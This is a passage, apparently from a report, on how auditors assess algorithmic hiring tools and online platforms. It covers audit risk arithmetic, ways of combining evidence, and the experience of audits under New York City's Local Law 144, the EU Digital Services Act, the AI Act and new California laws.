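An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. If a vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.95 and the true figure is 0.93, few readers would act differently. An error of the same size matters more if the vendor reports 0.81 and the true figure is 0.79, because the true ratio is below the four-fifths line. Several immaterial errors can also add up to a material one. Materiality is the same for both levels of assurance, so an auditor giving limited assurance looks for errors of the same size, but less thoroughly. Under the EU regulation, auditors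 must set the materiality threshold before they begin testing, which makes it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards.

These general rules don't tell an auditor which tests to run on a hiring tool. According to Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, the recent international standard ISO 42006:2025 covers audits of a company's system for managing AI but not assurance about individual AI systems, and nobody has yet aligned it with ISAE 3000. In August the IAASB (2026) put revisions to three of its financial audit standards out for consultation. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment.

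### Testing the system or checking the company's tests

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt financial auditing to algorithms in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks the system against a public list of conditions, all of which must hold, and publishes at least part of the result. Each condition must be specific enough for a clear yes or no.

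Lam and colleagues list 14 conditions for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the impact ratios, including whether the vendor can justify what it counts as a selection. Three concern who in the company is responsible for bias, and the other three concern how it assesses risks. The law explicitly requires only an analysis of the ratios, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't judge the calculation without knowing how the company made the choices behind it. For example, a risk assessment might show that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. Reaching that page may then be a better measure of selection than passing the cut-off.

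An auditor can check such conditions by direct assessment, testing the system herself, or by indirect verification, checking tests that the company runs. In indirect verification, the company submits documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and then verifies the evidence, perhaps by watching staff repeat a calculation.

Lam and colleagues built their list around indirect verification because it is more efficient for companies with dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They also worry that an auditor who runs her own tests may lack the detachment to judge how rigorous they were. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

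The worry about distance seems easier to deal with, because an auditor can publish her test plan in advance and let a second auditor repeat the work. An auditor who only checks the company's tests may never think of a test the company chose not to run. All six authors disclose that they worked for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits. BABL AI's review of the pymetrics tool relied on the vendor's tests, and the published summary contained totals that could not be right. Having the company run the large test and the auditor repeat a random part of it would avoid some of these problems.

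Neither approach solves the problem that the company usually pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues write that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible, or companies from looking for the most lenient auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. An auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose clients.

### The audit risk model

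Both the IAASB and the Commission divide the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a violation arises before anyone takes precautions. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Accountants often multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

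The auditor can control only detection risk, so she sets a target for audit risk, estimates inherent and control risk, and works out how thorough her tests must be. If the target is 5%, inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5 (the vendor's checks would catch half of all violations), detection risk can be as high as 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If she cannot rely on the vendor's checks at all, control risk is 1 and detection risk can be no higher than 6.25%.

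The last column of the table gives the number of random test cases an auditor needs to stay within the permitted detection risk. Here, that risk is the chance that a tool that fails on 1% of applicants passes every test. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest detection risk | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 207 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6.25% | 276 |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 299 |
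| 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% | 138 |

Relying on the controls saves 69 test cases in this example. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who wants to rely on controls for reasonable assurance must have evidence that they work in practice, not just a manager's description of them.

The 5% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all the tools audited rather than of those that pass. Imagine 1,000 tools with the risks in the first row. Violations arise in 800, and the vendors correct 400 of them. The auditor misses 12.5% of the remaining 400, so she passes 50 tools that break the rule, or 5% of the total. If she also passes all 600 compliant tools, 50 of the 650 tools with a clean report break the rule, or nearly 8%. The formula also leaves out the risk of wrongly accusing a compliant company, which the Commission's definition of audit risk includes.

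A more serious problem arises when the auditor and the company look for violations in the same way. Suppose the company's bias test missed 400 violations because the people in its test group didn't resemble real applicants. An auditor who repeats that test will probably miss them too. If she misses them all, audit risk is 40%. Detection risk therefore has to be the auditor's chance of missing the violations that the company missed, which may be much harder to find than the average violation.

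Nobody has a table of how often hiring tools break the rules before their makers take precautions, so 0.8 is a judgement. An auditor might base it on the tool's complexity, results from similar tools and the vendor's record, and a colleague with the same file could reasonably choose 0.6. The IAASB says that considering these risks is a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

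### Adding a document review to a test

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to update her confidence as evidence arrives. Suppose she starts with even odds that a tool complies, and the tool passes a test that 95% of compliant tools and 20% of violating tools would pass. A compliant tool is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely to pass as a violating one, a number called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83%, that the tool complies.

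She then reviews the vendor's documents and finds nothing wrong. She thinks this would happen with 90% of compliant vendors and 60% of violating ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply:

odds of compliance = 1 × 4.75 × 1.5 = 7.125,

so her confidence is 7.125/8.125, or about 88%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 1.5 in particular is a guess.

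Now suppose the documents merely repeat the result of the test she has already counted. They add no evidence, so their ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 4.75/5.75, or about 83%. Using a ratio of 1.5 instead would overstate her confidence by about five points, and the error grows with the number of documents. If the vendor supplies ten documents that all cite the same test and she gives each a ratio of 1.5, she will calculate a confidence of 99.6%.

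Most real evidence lies between these extremes. The correct ratio for the documents is the one for tools that have already passed the test. If 90% of the compliant tools that pass have clean documents, and 75% of the violating tools that pass also have them, the ratio is 1.2 and her confidence is 85%.

An auditor can check how far two pieces of evidence depend on each other by tracing both to their origin and asking whether one fault could make both wrong. A model card, a test report and a sales brochure may all rest on a single test. If the employer's files and the vendor's test both come from a log that omits unreadable résumés, the same gap distorts both, even though they look like separate sources. Testing the live system with new résumés would add more evidence than another report drawn from that log.

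### Separating missing evidence from contrary evidence

An auditor can arrive at even odds because she has strong evidence on both sides or because she has no evidence yet. Belief functions, a theory developed by the statistician Glenn Shafer, distinguish these situations. In *Integrating Statistical and Non-Statistical Audit Evidence Using Belief Functions*, Srivastava and Shafer (1993) give the example of an auditor who applies a procedure she considers 70% reliable to a company's accounts and finds no error.

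The accounts are sound if the procedure worked, but if it didn't, the clean result isn't evidence either way. She therefore assigns 0.7 to the claim that the accounts are sound and 0 to the claim that they are wrong, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Her belief in an error is 0, but its plausibility, the weight that her evidence doesn't rule out, is 0.3. Before she began, her belief in each claim was 0 and the plausibility of each was 1.

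If a second, independent procedure of the same reliability also gives a clean result, her belief that the accounts are sound rises to 0.91. The two results would provide no evidence only if both procedures were unreliable, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Dempster's rule is the general method for combining evidence in this way. It requires independent evidence, so here too, repeating the same procedure would leave her belief at 0.7.

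Srivastava and Shafer apply the method to a stock of 1,000 items, which the company values at $500 each on average. An average error of more than $25 would be material. The auditor already has a belief of 0.7 from other work and wants 0.91. She plans a sample of 72 items, expecting it to supply another 0.7, but the sample average is $485. That result supports a belief of 0.43, so the combined belief is 0.83.

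The auditor can refuse a clean opinion, ask the company to lower its average by $4.61, or sample more. In the example, she checks ten more items, gets a new average of $489, and reaches 0.912. Auditors should be careful about sampling more, because extending a sample that fell short gives the company another chance to pass, and the example doesn't adjust for that.

The theory also gives a better reading of the audit risk model. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* explains that the terms in the American accountants' version of the model can be read as plausibilities. A control risk of 1 then means that the auditor has no evidence that the controls work, whereas as an ordinary probability it would mean that she is certain they will fail. Srivastava (2010) lists applications of belief functions and Bayesian methods to other assurance problems, including fraud, information security and sustainability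 reports.

Belief functions can mislead an auditor who ignores how common violations are. Suppose 90 of 100 tools break a rule, and a procedure catches 70% of the violations and never accuses a compliant tool. It will pass 27 violating tools and 10 compliant ones, so only 10 of the 37 tools that pass, or 27%, comply. Yet a pass, taken alone, would support a belief of 0.7 in compliance. Dempster's rule gives the correct 27% only if the auditor knows the proportion of violators and includes it as separate evidence.

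### Laying out the argument claim by claim

Engineers use assurance cases for safety-critical systems. An assurance case is a written argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each claim to its support and to anything that could defeat it. Lam and colleagues write that their verification step builds on proposals to use claim-based assurance for AI.

Here is part of a case for the invented hiring vendor whose model card reported an impact ratio of 0.83. The broad claim is that the current tool does not put women at a material disadvantage.

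| Smaller claim | Support | Rebuttal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's impact ratio is at least 0.8 | The vendor's test of 12,000 applications | The test left out 600 applicants whose résumés the software failed to read | Defeated: the ratio for everyone is 0.77 |
| A recruiter reviews every rejection | All 60 sampled files show that someone opened them | Opening a file isn't reviewing it | Open until the auditor compares the interviews |
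| The vendor tested the version in use | A dated test report | The report covers version 3.2, and the vendor has released 3.4 | Open until someone tests 3.4 |

The 60 opened files might distract readers from the wrong ratio in a long written report, but they can't in the table, where they support a different claim. An assurance case also shows what the auditor never examined, as long as she writes down rebuttals she would prefer not to find. A vendor writing its own case has a strong incentive to leave those out, so someone else should add them.

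A conclusion that depends on several claims can also be less certain than any one of them. An auditor who is 90% confident of each of three claims can be 73% confident that all three are true if they are independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how the claims are related.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

The IAASB holds that a level of assurance "is not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". The strongest reason to agree is the lack of data. To learn how often violating vendors have clean documents, someone would need to review the documents of many vendors whose compliance is known from other evidence. The error rates of a statistical test are more reliable because they follow from the sample size and the design. Multiplying 4.75, which is calculated, by 1.5, which is a guess, gives a result that looks as exact as the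 calculated number.

The numbers also leave out anything the auditor didn't think of, such as forged logs or a rule that measures the wrong thing, and they are easy to adjust. An auditor under pressure to cut costs could lower the inherent risk in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.4, which would reduce the required number of test cases from 207 to 138.

Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove these problems. An auditor who writes that she has "high confidence" has also made assumptions about the vendor's honesty and the value of its documents, but readers can't see or challenge them. With numbers, a critic can change the assumptions and see how the conclusion changes. The auditor in the Bayesian example would have ended at 54% if she had started with a 20% chance of compliance and given the documents no weight, and above 98% if she had started at 90% and given them full weight.

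The range is too wide to justify including the 88% figure in a published opinion. The calculation is still useful for planning because it shows that her starting assumption affects the result far more than the documents do. Further testing would reduce that dependence more than another round of document review would.

### When sources conflict

Suppose the vendor's test gives women an impact ratio of 0.90, while the employer's records show that women got interviews at 0.70 times the rate of men. The average, 0.80, meets the four-fifths rule but doesn't describe either the test results or the employer's interviews. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to work out what further procedures would resolve such a conflict, and to consider evidence that contradicts the vendor as well as evidence that supports it.

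Two sources may differ because they measure different things. For example, the pass for pymetrics' pooled results was compatible with the later finding of adverse impact at 82 positions, because one covered the pooled results and the other covered individual positions. The auditor should therefore compare the sources' dates, versions, applicants and definitions of selection before deciding that one is wrong.

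If those match, she needs a test whose result depends on which explanation is true. Here she could submit the year's real applications to the vendor's test system and compare the scores with those in the employer's log:

- If the scores match and the tool recommends women at 0.90 times the men's rate, the rest of the gap arises after scoring, perhaps when recruiters choose among the recommended candidates.
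- If the scores match but the ratio of recommendations is 0.70, the people in the vendor's test didn't resemble the real applicants.
- If the scores differ, the employer is probably using another version or other settings.

She also has to consider how the conflict affects her other evidence. If the vendor tested the wrong version, all the figures from that test are doubtful, including those that nobody disputed. Under the EU regulation, an auditor with reasonable doubts about a platform's compliance with an obligation must run tests, because reading more of the platform's documents isn't enough. The IAASB standard requires her to record how she dealt with any evidence that contradicts her final conclusion on an important point.

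### Qualifying or refusing an opinion

Sometimes she can't resolve the conflict, or finds a violation. ISAE 3000 then gives her several options, depending on how much of the subject the problem affects:

| | Problem confined to part of the subject | Problem affects the conclusion as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor found a material error or violation** | Qualified opinion: sound "except for" the problem | Adverse opinion |
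| **The auditor couldn't get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion: sound "except for" the possible effects | Disclaimer, meaning that she gives no opinion |

The auditor may also withdraw from the work if the law allows it. If a vendor shares its records for every group except disabled applicants, a qualified opinion may be right. If the vendor won't let her establish which version of the system scored any applicant, she has little choice but to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. If the vendor refuses one procedure, that doesn't matter as long as she can get equally good evidence another way.

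An auditor who issues a disclaimer because she lacks evidence on some points must describe both the missing evidence and any material error she has found elsewhere. A disclaimer does not imply wrongdoing. An employer may have hidden nothing and still have only 30 applicants in each group, too few for a test to show whether the tool discriminates.

The Commission's regulation instead has the auditor reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each legal obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must still have complied to receive "positive with comments", so that conclusion is not equivalent to a qualified opinion. Lam and colleagues point out that New York City's hiring law doesn't require a tool to pass. They warn that even a simple pass or fail means little to readers until the industry agrees on what readers should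 do about each result.

### An early trial of third-party assurance

In January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released a prototype for outside reviews of AI systems. Their paper, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), uses "assurance" more broadly than accountants do, to mean a constructive review at any stage of a system's development. The reviewer interviews everyone from senior managers to the people affected, and collects data, code and documents. The reviewer then rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", covering both how the team worked and what it produced. The system gets one of four overall grades, the first of which is inadequate access to perform the evaluation.

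The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other, which was still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or with the systems, then asked six experts in auditing and governance what they thought of the method.

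The interviews revealed problems that testing the model would have missed. One manager said that the firm had built the tagging tool to show that it was doing something with AI. The team hadn't properly consulted the tool's intended users, and a designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool could not get concrete information about its effects. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so some knowledge had been lost before the reviewers arrived. Kim and colleagues conclude that when money is short, an early review may be the most valuable.

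The experts generally found the method comprehensive and easy to learn, but disagreed about how often reviewers would make mistakes and how serious the mistakes would be. Some staff without technical training struggled with the questions. The experts also doubted that companies would volunteer for it. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it.

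These results are weak evidence that the method works, and Kim and colleagues call them exploratory. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they never tested the half of the method that rates what a team produced. They didn't interview anyone who needed housing. PwC, an accounting firm, sponsored the university centre that funded the work. Two of the experts also wanted reviewers to form a lasting partnership with the company and help it improve. The reviewers' advice may be useful, but a reviewer who returned a year later would be judging the results of her own recommendations.

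### What assurance about a group leaves open for one person

Auditors working to ISAE 3000 decide what is material by considering the common needs of the report's users as a group, and don't ordinarily consider how an error might affect one particular user. The users of a hiring audit are mainly the employer and the regulator, and rejected applicants may not be among them.

Suppose the hiring software misreads one unusual date format and wrongly records an employment gap for 0.5% of applicants. If the agreed standard tolerates errors in 1% of cases, the auditor can correctly give a clean opinion even though the software misread 63 of 12,600 applicants' résumés. For an applicant who used that date format, an error was certain. Under the EU regulation, auditors should consider particular groups, such as minors, when they draw samples. This makes the evidence more specific, but it still describes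 a group rather than any one person.

A bad result for the group doesn't settle an individual case either. If the employer interviews 40% of men and 30% of women, it rejects 70 of every 100 women, but would have rejected only 60 at the men's rate. If the only change were ten additional interviews, ten of the 70 rejected women, or one in seven, would have been interviewed. An adverse opinion wouldn't show which ten, but it would give all 70 a reason to ask for a review.

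To find out whether her own rejection was right, the woman who scored 0.46 needs the data the software held about her, the software version that scored her, and a reason she can check. She also needs someone with the power to change the decision.

An auditor can't review every rejection, but she can test the process for correcting mistakes. She could submit 60 invented applications, have the employer's staff plant an error in each record, and then appeal as an ordinary applicant would. If the reviewers, who must not know about the exercise, find and correct all 60 errors, she can say with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about 5% of errors like these. A rejected applicant still wouldn't know whether the decision about her was right, but she would have good reason to think an appeal was worth making.

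## How audits required by law have worked

Researchers, journalists or companies initiated most of the audits described so far. When a law requires an audit, legislators decide what evidence the auditor must collect and who can see it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, in July 2023. The EU began requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms at about the same time. Enough audit reports have been published for outsiders to judge both regimes.

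### The calculation New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

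The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Age and disability are not included. These are three of the 14 combined groups in an example from the city's rules:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
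| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Native American women are the only one of the 14 groups with a ratio below 0.8, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. They make up less than 2% of the applicants, so the auditor may leave out their impact ratio, as long as the summary gives a reason, the number of applicants and the selection rate. This is statistically sensible, since a ratio based on 17 people is weak evidence. But Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups.

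If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women get scores, and 50 of each are above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. The audit would be correct under the rules but would not show this difference in interview rates.

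The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. Invented "test data" are allowed only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The auditor may pool the records of several employers, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, so an employer with 50 applicants could post an audit of 50,000 people who applied elsewhere. As the pymetrics study showed, pooling can also hide large disparities at individual positions.

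### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. If the warehouse employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and experience and availability 30% each, the law applies. If the employer gives each factor a third, the score no longer outweighs the others and the law probably doesn't apply, even though the software and the applicants are the same.

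In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues report that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted the notice.

These counts can't be turned into a rate of lawbreaking. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The count of notices may also be too low, because the students didn't submit applications and would have missed any notices sent afterwards. The sample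 came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, and warehouses or restaurants may behave differently.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. A year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, while a bad impact ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. Published audits are therefore likely to make the tools in use look better than they are.

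### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports. About three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make clear which they used.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group the same chance of landing above the median, so any large disparity in such an audit would be due to chance, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

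Reports based on real records could be hard to interpret too. The published audits of HireVue tools used by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same results. Pooling data from several employers could explain this without any wrongdoing, but readers can't tell how many of the people in JetBlue's audit applied to JetBlue. More than half of all the audits also contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

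At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were that low. The two results are closer than they seem because each audit contains many ratios, up to 23 if it covers every category. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they vary independently, about 40% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Both results also include small groups, whose ratios can fall below 0.8 by chance.

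Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x applicants are missing from the data, the group's true selection rate lies between

S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x).

The city's own example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Of the 390 Black applicants it counts, 170 were selected, an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, Black applicants would have a selection rate 1.27 times that of white applicants.

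Across the published audits with enough information, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. If the missing applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure is 28%. These percentages show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on people the auditor left out. They don't estimate how many tools have adverse impact, because both allow for the worst possible outcomes among the missing people.

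### The Comptroller checks the city's checks

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

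The department relied mainly on complaints. To test this, the auditors phoned 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. (Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out these bias audits.)

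The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available.

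Nobody has yet proved these 17 potential violations. They came from a list, based on work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published something. The comparison is good evidence that the department's reviews were poor, but it can't show how many employers ignore the law altogether.

In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources for more than a mainly complaint-driven approach. The first point is weak, because the department had hardly looked, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to:

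- explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, train staff to handle one, and track it to the end;
- consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly;
- check that employers renew their audits every year;
- interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and read the systems' documentation.

The department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It may investigate some of the potential violations the comptroller found, but would not commit to investigating all of them. The promised changes should improve how the department handles the cases that reach it, but they do much less about employers that disclose nothing.

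### How auditors examined four platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an outside firm to check their compliance with a long list of duties every year. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that the accompanying rules define a "test" broadly enough to include experiments on algorithms, and require auditors to justify the size of their samples and how they chose them. The rules leave the choice of method largely to the auditor.

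*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. It focuses on three sets of obligations that depend on how algorithms behave. Users must be able to change what the platform recommends and choose an option that doesn't profile them. Platforms may not show minors adverts based on profiling, and nobody may target adverts by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

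| | YouTube (audited by EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Advertising to minors | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users stated | Left the detection of minors unexamined, citing an open European Commission case |
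| Sensitive data in advertising | Checked that advertisers could not choose sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made the data controller responsible | Tested whether the platform blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

Solarova and colleagues don't count how often auditors tested algorithms themselves. Of the procedures they quote, only the before-and-after comparison at YouTube and the keyword test at TikTok clearly involve watching a system respond. The work on YouTube's age detection may have involved this too, but a reader can't tell. The other procedures mostly establish that a setting, a policy or a contract exists.

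An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" may still reach them by selecting people interested in glucose monitors. None of the three checks on sensitive data would detect that. To detect it, an auditor would need to buy adverts with permitted settings and find out who saw them, much as Imana and colleagues did with job adverts.

The audits' conclusions are also hard to compare. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG may have been more candid, or EY may have had better evidence than it published. If candour explains the difference, platforms have a reason to prefer an auditor that says less about what it couldn't test.

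The auditors have some defence. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe the tests in detail. The Act doesn't define the "reasonable certainty" with which a platform must know that a user is a minor, and it expressly exempts platforms from processing extra personal data to find out. Relying on stated age, as EY did, doesn't protect a 14-year-old who signed up as 19, but these provisions make it easier to justify legally, especially since Meta showed no adverts at all to users it had identified as minors.

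Solarova and colleagues want auditors to supplement these checks with automated accounts that behave like users. In their example, some accounts claim to be 14 to 17 and others 18 to 25, and all browse for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the younger accounts don't see significantly fewer personalised adverts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

This would be a better kind of evidence, but the proposed rule for interpreting it is wrong. An auditor with only a few accounts would often find no significant difference between minors and adults even if the platform had cut profiling of minors sharply, so failing to find one doesn't prove a violation. A platform tested with thousands of accounts could pass by showing minors slightly fewer profiled adverts than adults, although the law bans showing minors any. It would be better to compare minors with different interests.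 If young accounts that watch gaming videos see no more gaming adverts than young accounts that watch beauty videos, and the sample is large enough to rule out a difference that matters, the auditor has evidence that the platform isn't using those interests.

### The AI Act's technical file

The EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of decisions, including hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits. It relies first on documents. The provider of a high-risk system must keep a technical file that describes the system's purpose, design, training data and human oversight, and how the provider measured accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. The file must also include dated and signed test reports.

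Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring tools normally check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Public authorities can demand the documents and datasets afterwards. Under Article 74(13), they can also get the source code, but only on a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and they must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

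This order makes sense for most questions about disparities, because an authority can answer them better from outputs and records than from code, as the studies of pymetrics showed. It is riskier if a provider's documents are misleading, because the authority has to discover that they are insufficient before it can ask for the code.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on measuring and managing bias. If the Commission formally recognises such a standard, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard that accepted pooled results or a comparison at the median could therefore repeat New York's problems across the EU.

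### California regulates the auditors

California has started by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, and the public will be able to report misconduct.

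Registered auditors must not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit, which would have done more to discourage auditors from trying to please a future employer. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules.

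The second law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fees can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any company to hire one or undergo an audit.

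The legislature also removed a powerful incentive for developers to seek certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the bill that applied to lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that an AI system caused harm. The change is sensible because some of New York's audits could establish little, and a weak certificate would have shifted the burden of proof to the person with the least access to evidence.

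### Evidence through a lawsuit

Rejected applicants can also seek evidence through the courts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, after more than 100 rejections, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

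A lawsuit like Mobley's can force a vendor to produce documents and data that an outsider could never demand. It can also address issues that a narrow audit leaves out. New York City doesn't require auditors to examine age, so even perfect impact ratios would not rebut Mobley's claim about age. But lawsuits are slow, and applicants who never learn that software screened them are unlikely to bring one.

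### False comfort and useful records

Critics argue that a weak audit law can be worse than none, because a company can call its system audited without having to learn much about it. Gerchick and colleagues found examples of this in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

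These claims are unlikely to have reassured job applicants, since trained students often couldn't find the audits after clicking through nearly 20 pages. They seem more likely to have reassured employers choosing software and legislators who want to know whether the problem is under control. Neither group of researchers measured whether the audits changed anyone's opinion of a tool, so harm from false reassurance is plausible but unproven.

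Even a limited mandate creates records that outsiders can use. New York's law made employers publish figures that researchers could collect, compare and turn into an open dataset. It also exposed bad auditing. The totals in the published summary for pymetrics don't add up, and the comptroller could show that the city had missed problems in 32 companies' disclosures.

The records are easily lost, though. Employers often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report because it disappeared before they saved a copy. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format, which would cost little and prevent most of these losses.

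The argument that mandates build expertise has less support. The law did create some business for the eleven auditors who produced the reports in the dataset. But people learn from audits when someone checks the work and tells them what they got wrong. An auditor learns nothing about hiring software by generating random scores, and the city had a workbook and technical experts that its enforcement staff didn't use.

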